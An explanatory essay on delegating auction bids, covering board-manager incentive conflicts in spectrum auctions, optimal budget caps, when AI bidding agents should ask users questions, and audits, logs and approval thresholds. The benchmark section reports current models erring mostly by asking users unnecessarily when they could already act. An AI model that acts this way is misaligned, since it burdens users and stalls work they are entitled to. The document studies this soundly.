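In a spectrum auction, a company's board wants profit, but the managers who bid usually want the most valuable licences they can get. Bichler and Paulsen explain in *A Principal-Agent Model of Bidding Firms in Multi-Unit Auctions* that the money for licences often comes from outside the budget that determines managers' bonuses, while more spectrum helps managers meet their targets. The managers also know what each package is worth and have no reason to tell the board. The board could make the managers shareholders, but Paulsen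 and Bichler (2016), in an earlier paper of the same title, reject this because the shareholdings would have to be very large.

The simplest case has two companies and two identical licences. One licence is worth between 110 and 150 to each company, and the pair is worth between 160 and 190. Giving each company one licence creates at least 220 of value, more than the pair is worth to either company, so splitting the licences is always efficient. The companies submit sealed bids for one licence and for the pair, and winners pay what they bid.

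If the boards did the bidding, each could offer 80 for one licence and up to 160 for the pair, and each would win one licence for 80. A company that values one licence at 110 and the pair at 190 would then make 30, and it could make no more by bidding just over 160 for the pair. If the single bids were only 70, it would make 40 from one licence but almost 50 by bidding just over 140 for both, so the companies would no longer split the licences.

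The bids for the pair never win, but the seller splits the licences only if the two single bids add up to at least the highest bid for the pair. If one company made no serious bid for the pair, the other could offer much less than 80 for its single licence and still get it. So a company that values the pair at 190 has to bid 160 for it.

Suppose this company's board leaves the bidding to its managers, with budgets of 80 for one licence and 160 for the pair. The managers prefer two licences to one and don't mind the price, so they bid 160 for the pair and nothing for a single licence. The single bids now total 80, and the managers almost certainly win both licences. If one licence was worth 150 to the company, its profit falls from 70 to 30.

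If the board cut the budget for the pair to less than 80, the bid wouldn't beat even the rival's bid for one licence, but it would also no longer stop the rival from lowering its own bid. No pair of budgets solves both problems, even if the board knows exactly what the licences are worth. A bonus for settling for one licence might help, but it has to compensate the managers for everything they give up. In this example, a bonus of more than 15 leaves no bids that work.

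The problem is much easier in an ascending package auction, or with VCG payments. There the board can forbid bids for the pair, because it doesn't need a high bid to constrain the rival's bidding. If both boards do this, each company gets a licence at the starting price. But a board has to know that a split is the best outcome. For the laboratory in the earlier examples, banning bids for the full set of compute, data and priority would be a mistake, because the three are worth most together.

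Bichler and Paulsen see signs of both patterns in German spectrum auctions. In 1999, the two strongest bidders quickly settled for five blocks each, while in 2015 bidders held out for more. The contrast fits the model, but Bichler and Paulsen warn that many other things affect spectrum prices.

### When a budget works well

With a single item, a budget only has to stop the bidder from paying too much. *Optimally constraining a bidder using a simple budget* (Burkett, 2016) studies a manager who values an item more than the company does. The best budget equals the item's average value to the company in the cases where the budget limits the manager's bid.

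For example, the manager's value might be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 150, while the item is worth 80% of that to the company. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the cap should be 100. The manager's value averages 125 in the cases above the cap, and 80% of 125 is 100. More generally, if the highest possible value to the manager is M and the company's value is lower by a share α,

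best cap = M × (1 − α)/(1 + α).

Burkett proves that, under certain conditions on how likely the different values are, the board can't improve on such a cap by adding bonuses or burdensome paperwork. When winners pay their own bids, the same policy requires a lower cap, because bidders already offer less than their value. In the experiments in Burkett (2012), *Essays on Auction Theory*, students who set budgets allowed significantly higher bids when the winner paid the second-highest bid than when the winner paid their own.

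### Which of these problems an AI agent has

An AI agent has no bonus or career that depends on winning, so the conflict between boards and managers needn't arise. But a user can create it by telling the agent to win as much as possible within a budget. An agent that follows this instruction will bid like the managers. Telling it to maximise value minus price instead avoids this.

The managers' information advantage is also partly reversed. An agent may know more than the laboratory about prices and queues, but the laboratory knows more about its deadline and its client. The premise that the bidder can't pay for its own mistakes does hold fully.

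Burkett's calculation also applies to honest errors. The earlier agent that overstated every value by a quarter fits the example exactly, because the true values are 80% of its estimates. If its estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 150 and the rival's bid evenly from 0 to 200, the user's average regret is 0.75 without a cap and 0.33 with a cap of 100. But a user who knows the size of the error can remove the regret completely by multiplying all the agent's estimates by 0.8, which a board can't do. A cap is more useful when the user suspects that the agent overbids but doesn't know by how much.

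An overall budget does little to stop an agent from overpaying for a particular bundle. With a budget of 120, the laboratory's agent could still pay 119 for compute alone, which is worth 40. A separate cap for every bundle would prevent this, but to set the caps accurately, the laboratory would have to write out its full valuation, which it hoped to avoid.

### When the agent should ask

The user often has the missing information, so the agent can ask for it. Suppose the full set is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80 to the laboratory, and the agent can buy it at a known price. If the price is 95, buying without asking yields an average surplus of 5. If the agent asks first, it buys only when the set is worth 120, which raises the average surplus to 12.5, so the answer is worth 7.5. If the price is 70, the agent should buy in either case, so the answer is worth nothing.

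| Price | Average surplus without asking | Average surplus after asking | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If answering a question costs the laboratory 3 in staff time, the agent should ask only when the price is between 86 and 114. A rule based on confidence alone would have the agent ask at every price or at none, because its uncertainty about the value doesn't depend on the price.

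*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a method for language models. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and simulates the answers to several questions. It then asks the question with the largest expected benefit, provided the benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included choosing flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

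However, the method depends on the model's own probabilities. If the agent wrongly believes there is a 95% chance that the full set is worth 120, then at a price of 95 it will value the answer at 0.75 instead of 7.5 and skip a question that costs 3. For the same reason, an agent that has never heard of the laboratory's old machines won't ask about them.

An answer can also be useful without changing the agent's estimate. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes permission in the calculation. An agent that needs approval to spend more than 50 must ask before buying at 70, even though it already knows that buying is right.

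In a sealed auction, the agent doesn't know the price when it decides whether to ask the user. If a single rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and the winner pays the losing bid, the answer is worth only 1 on average. In an ascending auction, the agent can keep bidding without asking until the price reaches 80, because the set is worth at least that much. If the rival is still bidding then, the answer is worth 1.67. Waiting avoids some useless questions, although a package auction's activity rule may require the agent to ask earlier.

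### Several agents and one person

The downside of asking a question varies when several agents need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old orders for it, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

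Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If p is the chance that the records contain the fact and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after k failures is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

When p and α are both one half, this chance is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. At some point, asking the manager is better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may do best to ask sooner, because the manager can answer while it works.

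Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately can always pick the right question to answer next. They propose a rule that calculates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the rule's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct and that the agents know their chances of finding the facts, so the reductions would probably be smaller in practice.

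### Do current models ask at the right time?

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when missing information matters. A model should act if one option is right whatever the missing information turns out to be, and ask if the right option depends on it. If no option satisfies the user's constraints, more information about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the permitted change that gives up the least. For example, if the laboratory will pay at most 90 for the full set and the lowest price is 95, the agent might suggest raising the limit or doing without priority.

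The 4,320 tasks involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.57% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it could already have acted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks. These models seem more likely to bother the user unnecessarily than to act too soon. In the earlier dataset comparisons, older models guessed at missing preferences. The difference may be because Li and colleagues explicitly offered asking as an option.

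Stating exactly what each response had to contain, which was tested on half of the tasks, raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that were correct in every detail from 50.79% to 94.40%. Part of this gain came from formatting, because the original instructions hadn't clearly explained where to put some of the required information. But the share of correct decisions also rose, from 92.59% to 94.58%, and reached 97.59% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. A user could require similar evidence from a bidding agent by having it name two answers that would lead to different bids before it asks a question.

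The test ignores the burden of answering questions. At a price of 81, the right decision about the full set depends on whether it is worth 80 or 120, so under this test the agent should ask. But the answer is worth only 0.5, and few people would want to be interrupted for that.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to divide decisions between a person and an agent. An advisor proposes an action, which the person can accept or change. A coach comments on an action the person has drafted. A delegate acts without approval.

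In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips. The researchers assigned each person a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the game ended after nine turns. Everyone played one game with each kind of agent and could decide at every turn whether to use it. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared these groups with 72 groups from an earlier study, who played without AI and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain.

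| Agent available | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | People who would choose it for another game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 percentage points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 percentage points | 19% |
| None | | 21% |

The delegate's result is promising but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after a correction for testing three agents. The result also implies that groups with the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gain, more than the 59.5% that the agents reached in simulations where they made every move. Since people used the delegate for only about half of their offers, some of the improvement may be luck.

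The researchers' explanation is that people weaken the agent's advice. Those who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often towards a smaller trade than a larger one. After coaching, only 31% revised their offer. But completed trades that began with an AI proposal were almost as valuable with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The difference was bigger for trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate improved the other offers in the market, but acknowledge that better bargainers may also have chosen to play without it. Time pressure also favoured the delegate, because players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the model.

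The advisor's popularity doesn't show that it serves people best. Many players simply wanted to keep control, and nobody had told the players how good the agent was. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people did no better than chance at picking the agent that understood them.

Having a person review a bidding agent's proposals is more reasonable in a real auction than in this game. The researchers assigned the values, so the experiment couldn't test whether an agent understood its user's preferences. If an agent has misunderstood its user in a real auction, a person who reviews its proposals has some chance of noticing.

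Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent acts unless the user objects within a set time. This would suit a sealed auction, where the agent could show its draft bid a day before the deadline. It is less practical in an auction with short rounds, where the user would have to agree on limits in advance. A new user should probably start with an advisor for large purchases and delegate small, repeated ones once the agent has passed some tests.

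### Checks before and after the auction

Before the auction, the user can choose between pairs of bundles at realistic prices, and an auditor can compare these choices with the agent's predictions. For example, the earlier choice between buying the full set for 100 and buying compute and data for 75 would reveal the error if the agent valued the full set at 110.

However, a short test will miss some errors. An agent that is wrong about one pair in ten has a 12% chance of getting all 20 randomly chosen pairs right. Users make mistakes too, so a mismatch between the user's answer and the agent's is a reason to ask again before changing the valuation.

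During the auction, the agent can seek approval for anything above a threshold. This catches typing errors and extravagant bids, as long as the user checks the bid itself and not only the agent's description of it. It doesn't catch bids that are too low. An agent that values the full set at 50 would never reach a threshold of 90, and the laboratory would lose the set without being asked. Many small purchases can also add up without any of them needing approval, so the threshold should apply to the running total too. As with a budget, the user has to say whether the threshold applies to the bid or the payment.

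The agent should also keep a log of the value it used for each bundle, with the date and whether the user stated the value or the agent inferred it. An auditor can then find outdated instructions and check whether the agent overvalued the bundles it bought. The auditor should also recalculate the bids from the logged values, since models sometimes bid less than the value they were given. A log won't reveal a goal that the user never mentioned, or a bundle that the agent never considered.

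Finally, the auctioneer can replay the auction with corrected values. For the agent that added up the values of single items, a replay would raise the laboratory's surplus from 10 to 25 and reveal a loss that the laboratory would otherwise never see. The laboratory should write down its corrected values before it learns the result, so that the prices don't influence them.

A replay requires the rivals' bids, which are usually secret. With VCG payments, the auctioneer could instead tell the laboratory what each bundle would have cost, but the price of 70 for compute would reveal the hospital's bid. The auctioneer could avoid this by running one replay itself and reporting only the lost surplus, but the laboratory could still work out the rivals' bids if it could request many replays with different values. In an auction with several rounds, a replay is only approximate, because rivals might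 have responded differently to the corrected bids. Replays also miss errors that happened to do no harm against these rivals.

### Who pays for a mistaken bid

The law does not yet seem clear on who is responsible when an AI agent makes a costly deal. Zhu and colleagues, who are not writing as lawyers, call it highly ambiguous how blame would be divided among the user, the algorithm and the developer. In the closest case described so far, the American regulator held National Telecom responsible for its assistants' bids, but that decision concerned human assistants and the rules of one auction. It doesn't settle whether a user could recover the money from the company that supplied the agent.

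A user should assume that the auctioneer will demand payment from the registered bidder. Any right to recover the loss will probably depend on the user's contract with the agent's supplier, which should specify who pays if the agent exceeds its limits or bids using a value the user never approved. The log would be the main evidence in a dispute.
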